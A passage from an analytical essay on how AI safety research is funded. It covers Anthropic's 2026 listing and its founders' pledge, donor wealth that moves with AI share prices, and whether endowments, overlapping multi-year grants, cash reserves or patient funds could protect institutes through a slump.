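The payments the OpenAI Foundation has published so far are much smaller, and many have nothing to do with safety research. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 American non-profits that will share $50 million, an average of about $307,000 each. They include a legal aid office in California, a jazz workshop in Nashville and a Hawaiian newsroom. Together with a first round of $50 million in 2025, these grants come to 0.4 per cent of the $25 billion.

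The OpenAI Foundation says it has a separate AI Resilience programme and appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, to its board in September 2026. These are reasons to expect safety grants in future, but a researcher planning for 2027 needs committed funding to hire anyone.

### Anthropic's listing and its founders' pledge

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It had sold $81 billion of shares to the public at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*.

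The seven founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their shares. At the listing price, these are worth $112 billion, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same price, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, and it matches employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own. By comparison, Coefficient has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014.

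None of the founders has pledged a specific amount to AI safety. The same report mentions global health, animal welfare and a children's savings programme among the possible beneficiaries, and quotes the historian Benjamin Soskis, who thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

Donors will also have to wait before they can sell or give away many of their shares. Employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35 per cent after the company's first results. After that, most employees must set the number of shares, price and date of each sale at least 30 days in advance, and many must do so at least 60 days in advance. The founders must hold most of their shares for about a year. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, they can transfer up to 29 per cent of their holdings from about May 2027 and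 the rest from about November 2027, or slightly earlier if the company has published certain results by then. The founders have therefore promised shares at November 2026 prices but can give most of them away only at 2027 prices.

Anthropic's shares closed 17 per cent above the issue price on their first day, then fell by as much as 10 per cent before trading opened the next morning, but stayed above $83. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026) describes a wider slump over the same two days. South Korea's main share index fell 4.7 per cent, Taiwan's fell by as much as 6.4 per cent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell for the sixth day in a row. Shares in Nvidia and other chipmakers also dropped, and one strategist expected investors to mark down AI companies generally. The falls came at an awkward time for charities that had spent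 the year preparing for Anthropic's money, though they did not amount to a crash.

### Correlated donor wealth

*Correlated donor wealth* means donors' fortunes that rise and fall with the industry their grantees work on. Anthropic's founders, for example, have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. In February 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* calculated that the pledge was worth about $37.8 billion. Nine months later the same pledge was worth three times as much. If the shares lost 80 per cent of their value from that level, it would be worth about $22 billion.

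Coefficient's main donors are also exposed, though they are more diversified. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and he and Tuna moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025 so that any large profit would go to charity. Forbes India's *Change agents* puts its estimated value in November 2025 at $500 million. A later Forbes estimate put the stake at up to 0.8 per cent of the company, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. At the listing price, 0.8 per cent would be worth $12 billion. Good Ventures reported another $10.1 billion in its latest tax filing, including shares in hundreds of listed companies.

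Suppose Anthropic's shares fall by 80 per cent, and the other assets by 28 per cent, the median loss of large grantmakers in 2008.

| | Before the fall | After the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic stake, at the upper estimate | $12.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Good Ventures' other assets | $10.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| Total | $22.1 billion | $9.7 billion |

The total falls by 56 per cent, or by 47 per cent if the stake is only half the upper estimate. The calculation leaves out the couple's personal fortune of about $11 billion.

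After this crash, the donors would have about as much as Good Ventures had without the Anthropic stake, so they could probably still afford to give what they gave in 2025. But Coefficient committed $351 million to AI safety that year, and its grantees have since got used to a funder that gives $1 billion. Returning to the 2025 level would cut funding by about two-thirds, and the grantees might have to dismiss most of the people they had hired during the boom.

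A stall in AI would probably reduce public interest as well. Students would choose other subjects, politicians would stop asking about loss of control, and new donors would find other causes. Neural network researchers faced a similar loss of interest in the mid-1990s, and several kept working with money that did not depend on their field's success. Gatsby's money came from supermarkets, and the province that funded Richard Sutton's chair at Alberta depended on oil and gas. AI safety research has few funders whose money is independent of AI. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is coming to depend on AI companies' valuations.

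### How likely is a crash, and would it matter?

People in the field have begun to discuss the danger. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, written for a strategy summit, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter thought the chance was "not that low", and higher than the 10 per cent that Claude had estimated. These are guesses, and Claude is made by one of the companies concerned. But even a 10 per cent chance is high for an event that could remove two-thirds of the field's largest source of money.

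Another person replied that it may not matter, because money for AI safety would be worth much less if AI stalled. This argument has some merit, since spending now is less urgent if dangerous systems are twenty years away instead of five, and a slump would also make researchers cheaper to hire.

The reply depends, though, on share prices falling because the technology has stopped improving. They could fall while AI systems continued to improve, because companies had built more data centres than they could pay for or because cheap rivals had taken their customers. Chen gives another example, in which the government shuts down Anthropic in favour of a competitor. The founders' pledge would then be worth almost nothing, but safety research would be needed as much as before. Even if progress did stall, research that needs ten years would benefit from starting before progress resumed. Funders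 who stopped paying for neural network research in the 1990s could reasonably have said that the subject wasn't urgent.

The pledges are also so large that a crash would still leave a lot of money. The $22 billion left from the founders' pledge in the example is nearly three times what Coefficient has given in its history. If they gave a tenth of that to AI safety over ten years, they would give $220 million a year, more than Coefficient committed in 2024. This is a reason for optimism if the founders keep their promise when they are much less rich than they expected to be and giving away 80 per cent of what remains feels like more of a sacrifice.

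### What happened in 2022 was different

The money available for AI safety research fell in 2022, even as AI advanced quickly. FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The two fortunes that supported most of the research had shrunk for reasons unrelated to AI, one because of fraud and a slump in cryptocurrency and the other because investors had lost confidence in Meta. Independence from AI shares did not protect the field, because it relied on two donors who happened to lose money in the same year.

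The years after 2022 were also easier than the aftermath of an AI crash would be, because the AI boom helped to repair the damage. ChatGPT made the public and governments take AI's risks more seriously just when researchers needed new supporters. Meta's shares recovered within about a year, partly because investors became enthusiastic about AI, and Tallinn's early investment in Anthropic became very valuable. After an AI crash there would be no such boom to help, so two years is probably the wrong estimate of how long recovery would take.

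When FTX collapsed, charities had to return its money because its customers and other creditors had a claim on it. Jeff Kaufman, who works at a biosecurity non-profit, told Transformer that charities would not have to return donations of honestly earned Anthropic shares, even if the whole AI industry collapsed. Grantees could lose future grants in such a crash, but would keep the money they already had.

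### Several funders, but the same few fortunes

Many organisations have tried to find more funders since 2022. Coefficient encourages this, and says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. The number of funders a grantee lists on its website is still a poor guide to how secure its funding is. FAR.AI, which researches AI safety and runs events for the field, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its principal supporters included Coefficient, SFF, Schmidt Sciences and a research centre at Georgetown University. But the main donors behind both Coefficient and SFF hold shares in Anthropic, and Coefficient also funds the Georgetown centre.

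The Long-Term Future Fund had the same weakness in 2022, when 40 per cent of its money came from Open Philanthropy. Applicants whom Open Philanthropy had already turned down were partly asking for the same donor's money.

Diversified donors are safer, though less so than they used to be. Good Ventures' shares in hundreds of listed companies would have protected it well against trouble at one company. But when AI shares fell in November 2026, the main American and Asian indices, which are heavily weighted towards chipmakers and large technology companies, fell too. One person who commented on Chen's questions had talked to Anthropic employees who seemed to think that a slowdown in AI would bring down the whole economy. If those employees are even partly right, a donor who sold Anthropic shares and bought an index of large companies would still have a good deal of money in AI.

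### Funders who own the companies under study

Some critics worry more about what these donors will pay for than about how much they can give. METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, announced $71 million of new commitments over six months in 2026. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund METR through Good Ventures and Coefficient, which would give METR's funders an interest in favourable reviews of Anthropic's models. Protos reported the allegation without checking it.

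The links between the organisations are looser than this suggests. METR refuses money from AI companies, although they let it use their models for free. Coefficient is legally separate from Good Ventures, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, says Coefficient did not receive the Anthropic shares. Moskovitz says he gets no personal benefit from them. A chain of grants and shareholdings is not evidence that anybody influenced a test result. If METR published an unjustifiably favourable report, other researchers could often expose it by testing the same model.

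Organisations that never got a grant would be harder to notice. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted by Transformer, predicted that donors from the industry would hesitate "to bite the hand that feeds them". Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. She has a stake in the matter, and funders can have other reasons for turning down a protest group, but outsiders cannot easily tell why a foundation rejected an applicant. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

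The problem will grow when Anthropic's employees start to give. Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy and earlier co-founded Open Philanthropy, has written that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of non-profit that might do the reviewing. Such a non-profit might meet the rule because it would own no Anthropic shares, but it would still receive more money when those shares did well.

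A company has most reason to cut corners on safety when it is short of money and losing ground to rivals. If its shares were falling at the same time, its employees and early investors would have less to give to the organisations that check its work.

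## Could endowments, multi-year grants and reserves protect AI safety research?

A research organisation can prepare for a fall in its donors' fortunes by acquiring an endowment, arranging overlapping multi-year grants, or building a reserve (money held back to cover its costs if income stops). The costs of these methods differ greatly. This section compares them using a hypothetical institute that spends $10 million a year and whose donors all have AI fortunes.

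### An endowment of $250 million

The institute would never need another grant if it owned enough investments and spent only 4 per cent of them a year. For that it needs

$10 million ÷ 0.04 = $250 million

and the investments have to earn 4 per cent above inflation on average. The same money would pay for 25 such institutes for a year. The $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026 would endow four. The cost is lower when a funder has more money than good projects, because the money would otherwise sit in the funder's own account.

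The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that campaigns on AI policy and makes research grants, received money on this scale in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency. The gift had no conditions and part of it serves as an endowment, according to FLI's *Finances*. FLI takes no money from governments or AI companies, and the gift leaves it free to criticise both. In 2025 it did little fundraising and covered the shortfall from these funds.

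The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is spending its money faster than an endowment would, though. Siviq, a data site built on US tax filings, shows FLI's assets falling from about $537 million in 2021 to $6.3 million in 2024, probably because most of the money went to related charities. One of them, the Lightcone Foundation, held $147.7 million in 2022. FLI's *Financial Statements* show that it spent $46.2 million in 2025 and received $45.2 million from Lightcone. That grant was nearly a third of what Lightcone held in 2022, although Lightcone may have received more money since. An endowment paying out 4 per cent a year would need about $1.15 billion to support FLI's 2025 spending.

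FLI could have set up a permanent endowment. At 4 per cent, the full $537 million would have paid $21.5 million a year, slightly more than the $19.5 million FLI spent on its own work in 2025, but this would have left almost nothing for the $26.7 million in grants it made to other charities. Buterin attached no conditions, so FLI was free to spend the money faster instead. A donor who wants an institute to last has to make that a condition of the gift. FLI's executive director also sits on Lightcone's board, so the people who spend the money have a say in how much to save.

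An endowment also fails if it holds the wrong investments. If the invented institute's donors gave it AI shares and it kept them, a 60 per cent fall in their value would leave $100 million, which would pay $4 million a year. The trustees could keep spending $10 million a year, but at a return of 4 per cent the money would run out in about 13 years.

### Grants that overlap

Multi-year grants, in which the funder commits at the start to pay for several years, need no large sum up front. Suppose the institute has three grants, each paying a third of its budget for three years, and one expires each December. If all new money stops in January, the remaining grants cover 67 per cent of the budget in the first year, 33 per cent in the second and nothing in the third. They pay $10 million in total, a full year's spending, and because the money is spread over two years, the institute has time to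 shrink without dismissing everybody at once.

If the institute had a single three-year grant for its whole budget, its protection would depend on when the slump came. It would have two years of money left if the slump came at the end of the grant's first year, and none if it came at the end of the third.

Longer grants give more protection. If a funder makes *n*-year grants and an equal share expires each year, the money it has promised but not yet paid equals (*n* − 1)/2 years of its budget, or two years for five-year grants. But a funder that gives $1 billion a year through five-year grants always owes its grantees $2 billion, and can redirect only a fifth of its budget each year. That is a real drawback in AI safety, where the most useful research may change as quickly as the models do.

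Funders sometimes make such commitments. Open Philanthropy (2018) recommended a grant of $5.2 million over three years to Founders Pledge, a London charity that encourages technology entrepreneurs to promise charities part of the proceeds from selling their companies. The grant was for general support, so Founders Pledge could use it for whatever it needed most.

Judging by its accounts, FLI seems to promise less. American accounting rules require a charity to record a grant as a debt as soon as it promises the money unconditionally. At the end of 2025, after giving away $26.7 million that year, FLI owed its grantees $43,000. It may have promised some of them later instalments that depend on conditions, which would not appear in the accounts until the grantees met them. But grantees can count on conditional money only if they are sure of meeting the conditions.

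Even an unconditional promise depends on the funder's ability to pay, as the FTX Future Fund's grantees found in 2022. A funder can guard against running short by moving the full amount out of volatile shares on the day it makes the promise. If it keeps the money in AI shares and plans to sell some each year, the promise is most likely to fail in the slump its grantees fear.

### A reserve of $18 million

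A reserve is money that the institute itself controls. An AI crash could cut Coefficient's grants by about two-thirds, so a fall of 60 per cent is a reasonable one to plan for. If it lasted three years and the institute wanted to keep everyone, it would need

0.6 × $10 million × 3 = $18 million

If the institute kept this reserve in shares that also fell 60 per cent, it would have $7.2 million, enough to fill the gap for a little over 14 months. A reserve against a slump therefore belongs in cash or short-term government bonds, which earn less. If shares return 5 percentage points more in an average year, avoiding them costs the institute $900,000 a year, or 9 per cent of its budget, and many boards would be tempted to take the extra return.

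Overlapping grants make the reserve cheaper. Suppose a funder replaces each expiring three-year grant with one worth 60 per cent less. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Year of the slump | Income without overlapping grants | Income with them | Gap with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The gap over three years is $12 million instead of $18 million. If the institute also cuts its spending to $8 million a year, the gap falls to $6 million, or about seven months of normal spending. Most of the protection comes from the grants and the early cut, but the reserve still matters because the institute can't be sure of making the cut in time.

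Some organisations already hold this much. The *Audited Financial Statements 2024* (2026) of the Foresight Institute, a Californian charity that supports work on several emerging technologies, show $4.7 million without donor restrictions and spending of $3.7 million in the year. If Foresight could turn all of the unrestricted money into cash, it could run for about 15 months without new income. It had another $4.2 million that donors had restricted to certain purposes or periods. The invented institute would need about $12.5 million to last as long, slightly more than the gap it has to fill with overlapping grants.

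FLI had $4.3 million at the end of 2025, enough for about five weeks of spending. That would be alarming for an ordinary charity, but Lightcone backs FLI. This is another way to hold a reserve, with one body keeping it for several organisations and sending money where it is most needed. A shared reserve can be smaller than separate ones combined, because the organisations don't all lose the same grants at the same time. But they could all lose this support if one board changes its mind.

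To save $12 million over four good years, the institute would have to raise $3 million a year more than it spends, or 30 per cent more than its work costs. Donors are likely to agree to this only during a boom, when the reserve seems least necessary.

### The argument for waiting

All this money could pay for research today, and people who care about AI safety disagree about how much of it funders should save.

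A theoretical case for saving comes from the Oxford economist Philip Trammell. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity*, considers funders who care about the same cause but are not equally patient. He begins with one person who decides alone how fast to spend a fixed budget. The best plan is to spend the same share, α, of whatever remains each year:

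α = (*r*γ − *r* + δ) / γ

Here *r* is the return on investments, δ is impatience, the yearly rate at which the person discounts future benefits, and γ measures how quickly returns diminish as more is spent in any one year. When γ is 1, the formula reduces to α = δ, so somebody who discounts the future by 1 per cent a year spends 1 per cent of the budget.

Two funders of the same cause differ much more than this. In the simplest case, the impatient funder pays for everything until its money runs out, while the patient one spends nothing and lets its investments grow. The patient funder then pays for everything, and its money does more good than it would have done earlier.

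When impatient funders control nearly all the money for a cause, a compulsory spending minimum, such as the 5 per cent rule for American foundations, therefore harms a small patient funder almost as much as losing its whole budget would. The funder has to spend in years when others are already spending, which leaves it much less for the years when it would be the only funder.

Trammell's model assumes that funders have fixed budgets, earn a constant rate of interest and never reach an end date. None of these assumptions fits AI safety, where new donors keep arriving, donors' investments can lose half their value in a year, and research may be useless if it comes after the dangerous systems. The model is also about patience rather than insurance, so a patient funder in it would wait even if nobody expected a slump. The idea that money is most valuable when other funders have gone still applies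 to AI safety.

### A fund that waits

Trammell's research inspired the Patient Philanthropy Fund. Founders Pledge launched it in 2021 with $1 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, according to Founders Pledge's *Introducing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*. Trammell sits on the committee that manages it. The money is invested in a low-cost global share index fund, and the committee plans to make large grants only at "an extraordinary time, need or opportunity". An early proposal, *Long term investment fund at Founders Pledge*, argued that a patient investor can profit from other people's impatience, because they will accept a low price for future resources.

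The fund now has $3.2 million, according to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund*. It makes one small grant a year to keep its committee in practice, and has given $2,000, $2,600 and $5,393. The last went to METR in September 2025. Founders Pledge pays the running costs, so the fund can save almost all its money.

The Patient Philanthropy Fund is still too small to protect anyone, since all its money would keep the hypothetical institute open for about four months. According to Founders Pledge's *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, the fund would become independent when it reached $100 million, or after ten years if it had at least $10 million by then. At an annual return of 7 per cent it would have about $4.6 million in 2031, so it needs more than $5 million in new gifts to become independent that year.

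The fund's terms are also vague about when to spend. FTX collapsed within a year or so of the fund's launch, and the first grant, of $2,000, came ten months later. The fund was too small to have made much difference, and its purpose is to safeguard humanity over the very long term, not to rescue charities. But an institute that hoped for help in a slump would need a fund with a definite rule for when to pay out.

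### The argument for spending faster

Cook and Corlouer (2022) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Their model has a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AGI's risks and can spend it on research or on influence over AI developers. Unspent money grows. Research and influence accumulate, with diminishing returns, and together determine how prepared the world is when AGI arrives.

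In the model, the chance that things go well rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve. Extra preparation makes little difference when the world is very unprepared, a great deal in the middle, and little again when the world is nearly ready. The model averages this chance over all the years in which AGI might arrive and searches for the spending plan with the highest average.

The best plan is usually to spend much faster than an endowment would. The table gives the approximate average share of the money that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030, depending on when AGI is expected and how hard it is to make safe.

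| Difficulty | AGI around 2030 | AGI around 2040 | AGI around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the AI safety community was spending at most 3 per cent of its capital a year. They also tested a plan in which the funder spends exactly what the investments earn, as a permanent endowment does. The best plan in their model usually beat it by 5 to 15 per cent, a loss some donors may accept in return for permanence. Constant spending of 4 per cent a year does much worse if AGI is close. The best plan beat it by 39 per cent with medium difficulty and a 2030 AGI timeline, but by less than 2 per cent with hard problems and a 2050 timeline.

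These figures depend on about 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". In an earlier model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate was no more than 5 per cent a year, even if AGI came early. One reader of Cook and Corlouer's forum post, *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, thought they had set the risk of other catastrophes much too high, which makes waiting look worse. The reader also found it odd that the heaviest spending came after the most likely year for AGI to arrive.

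The model's treatment of money is a more serious weakness for anyone worried about a slump. Cook and Corlouer estimated the effective altruism community's wealth at $32.3 billion in October 2022 and assumed that it was growing by 20 per cent a year. More than half of it was Sam Bankman-Fried's, and FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. Their model leaves out crashes. Under the model, a funder with less money should also spend a smaller share of it and save until it can reach the steep part of the curve. That would make a crash worse, whereas a counter-cyclical funder spends a larger share in a slump.

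Funders have since moved towards the faster rates. If Coefficient commits $1 billion to AI safety and related work in 2026, that is about 4.5 per cent of its main donors' charitable assets, using the upper estimate of $22.1 billion. Those assets also pay for global health and other causes, so the $1 billion must be a larger share of the money meant for AI safety.

This urgency rests on the view that powerful AI may arrive within a few years, and that later research will come too late to influence how companies build it. The website of Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind opens with the statement that "the world is not ready for transformative AI". Money may also be scarcer now than it will be soon. Stan reports that Coefficient's Alexander Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. A dollar saved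 until 2029 would then be a smaller share of total giving. Trammell's patient funder waits because other funders will have run out of money, but Berger's forecast implies that they will have more.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* questions whether funders should concentrate so heavily on the next few years. Some work pays off mainly if AI takes longer, such as the slow work of building a community of safety researchers in China. Forethought points out that funders sometimes lose something by postponing this work. This supports secure funding even if no one holds money in reserve, because the work has to start now and needs people who expect to be paid for ten years.

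### How likely would a stall have to be?

Saving money for research is more worthwhile if total funding is likely to fall than if it is likely to grow. Cook and Corlouer assume that the amount of new research a year is proportional to spending to the power of 0.3, so doubling spending produces only 1.23 times as much research. The value of an extra dollar is then proportional to *x*⁻⁰·⁷, where *x* is total spending. If an extra dollar is worth 1 today, it will be worth 0.46 if funding triples during a boom, and 1.90 if AI progress stalls and funding falls by 60 per cent.

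Let *p* be the probability of a stall. Saving a dollar is better than spending it now if

1.90*p* + 0.46(1 − *p*) > 1

which requires *p* to be more than 37 per cent. The table gives the break-even probability for other cases.

| | Funding falls 60% in a stall | Funding falls 90% in a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Funding doubles otherwise | 30% | 9% |
| Funding triples otherwise | 37% | 12% |

If a stall has a 10 per cent chance, which was Claude's estimate for a crash in the leading AI companies, and would cut funding by 60 per cent, the field as a whole should not save much. But some institutes would keep most of their income and others would lose nearly all of it. For research that depends on a single donor, the right-hand column is the relevant one. The calculation therefore supports modest reserves at organisations with few funders much better than it supports a large fund for the whole field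 or endowments of $250 million.

The formula ignores the possibility that a dollar saved until after dangerous systems exist will be worth nothing, which raises the break-even point. On the other hand, it counts only the research a team fails to do during a slump, even though a team that breaks up then takes years to rebuild. AI shares could also crash without any stall in AI itself, so the probability that matters for a reserve is higher than the probability of a stall.

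### Holding AI shares on purpose

*Mission hedging* means investing so that a funder has the most money when its mission most needs it. A funder worried about AI might buy shares in AI companies. If AI advances quickly, the danger grows, but the shares also rise in value and the funder can pay for more safety research. If AI stalls, the shares lose value, but there is less need for safety spending.

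Insurance against a slump requires the opposite investment, because it has to pay out when AI companies do badly. The choice between the two strategies depends on when a dollar is more useful. Under the assumptions above, an extra dollar is worth 0.46 in a boom that triples funding and 1.90 in a slump that cuts it by 60 per cent, a ratio of about four. A dollar would be more useful in the boom only if the danger then made a given amount of research more than four times as valuable as in a slump. That is a reasonable belief for somebody who thinks a stall would postpone dangerous AI for decades, but probably not for somebody who expects a stall of three years.

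This comparison assumes that AI shares are fairly priced. Investors who know the shares are underpriced have a reason to buy them regardless of their mission, but few foundations should be confident that they know better than the market.

The field's main donors already have a very large hedge of this kind in their AI shares, whether or not they planned it. A smaller funder that buys AI shares adds to money that would be plentiful anyway, so it would do more good by holding something else. The Patient Philanthropy Fund plans to consider "mission-aligned" investments only when it reaches $10 million. Until then its global index fund, like any other, has a fair amount of money in large technology companies.

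A funder and its grantees can each follow one of the two strategies. The funder can hold AI shares for the long run if it keeps enough cash to cover the grants it has promised for the next few years, as the Gatsby foundation does. The grantees should keep their reserves in cash or government bonds. They have no reason to invest the money that pays their staff in AI shares, since an AI boom would bring them new grants anyway.

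### Drift, weak work and idle money

Critics of secure funding say that it lets an institute drift from its purpose, and it can. The Navy contract that supported Frank Rosenblatt's perceptrons ended up paying for experiments on rats. An AI safety institute with $250 million might turn to whatever its senior staff found interesting, or to work that helped AI companies build more capable systems.

Two-year grants would prevent some of this drift, but regular reviews can too, without putting the whole budget at risk each time. The Gatsby unit has kept its core funding through several such reviews. Reviewers have to be willing to criticise the institute, which is hard to arrange in a small field where many of them share its donors. Drift is also sometimes an improvement, as when IDSIA moved from human language to machine learning.

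Secure funding may also protect weak work. Some institutes deserve to lose their funding, and a reserve of $18 million would let a bad one carry on for nearly two years without income. The scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute supported for long periods had more flops as well as more successes, so some waste is to be expected. But institutes can lose grants for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. An institute that loses its grants while similar ones keep theirs has probably lost its funders' confidence, but if they all lose grants in the same year, a fall in the donors' share prices is a more likely reason.

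A funder can write this distinction into the terms of a reserve. For example, the institute could spend all of it if its field's main funders cut their total grants by a third. Otherwise, it could spend only enough to close down, giving staff notice and students the money to finish. Similarly, the System Development Foundation left RAND money for its unfinished grants. The rule would need timely figures on grants, because annual totals can appear months after cuts begin.

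These terms would not help newcomers, because reserves and overlapping grants protect those who were in favour during the boom, and a young researcher with a new idea has neither. A pooled fund that accepted applications only during a slump would help newcomers more, and it could also hire people whom other institutes had let go.

Donors also tend to think that an organisation with money in the bank does not need theirs. Fortune (2026) reported that the Marguerite Casey Foundation would raise its payout and give at least $500 million over ten years, partly to push other foundations to act more urgently after cuts in federal funding. Many non-profit leaders thought that funders had done too little. Trammell describes similar criticism of donor-advised funds, accounts in which Americans set money aside for charity and choose the recipients later. These funds held almost $150 billion, and in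 2021 two senators proposed a law to make them pay out faster. Trammell replies that holding the money back can be rational for patient donors who think that others are spending too fast. He does not show that most of the money comes from such donors, and some of it presumably comes from people who have not got round to giving it away.

The institute can best answer suspicion about its reserve by publishing how many months of spending the reserve should cover, under what conditions the institute can use it, and what happens to any excess. Otherwise, outsiders can easily misjudge an organisation from its accounts. Foresight's 15 months of reserves look much safer than FLI's five weeks, but FLI can call on a related foundation that held $147.7 million in 2022.

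Funders have to cooperate as well. If the institute saves $3 million and its main funder cuts the next grant by the same amount, the institute must spend its savings to cover the gap, and next time it will not bother to save. A funder can prevent this by promising to ignore a reserve of up to, say, 15 months of spending when it sets the size of a grant.
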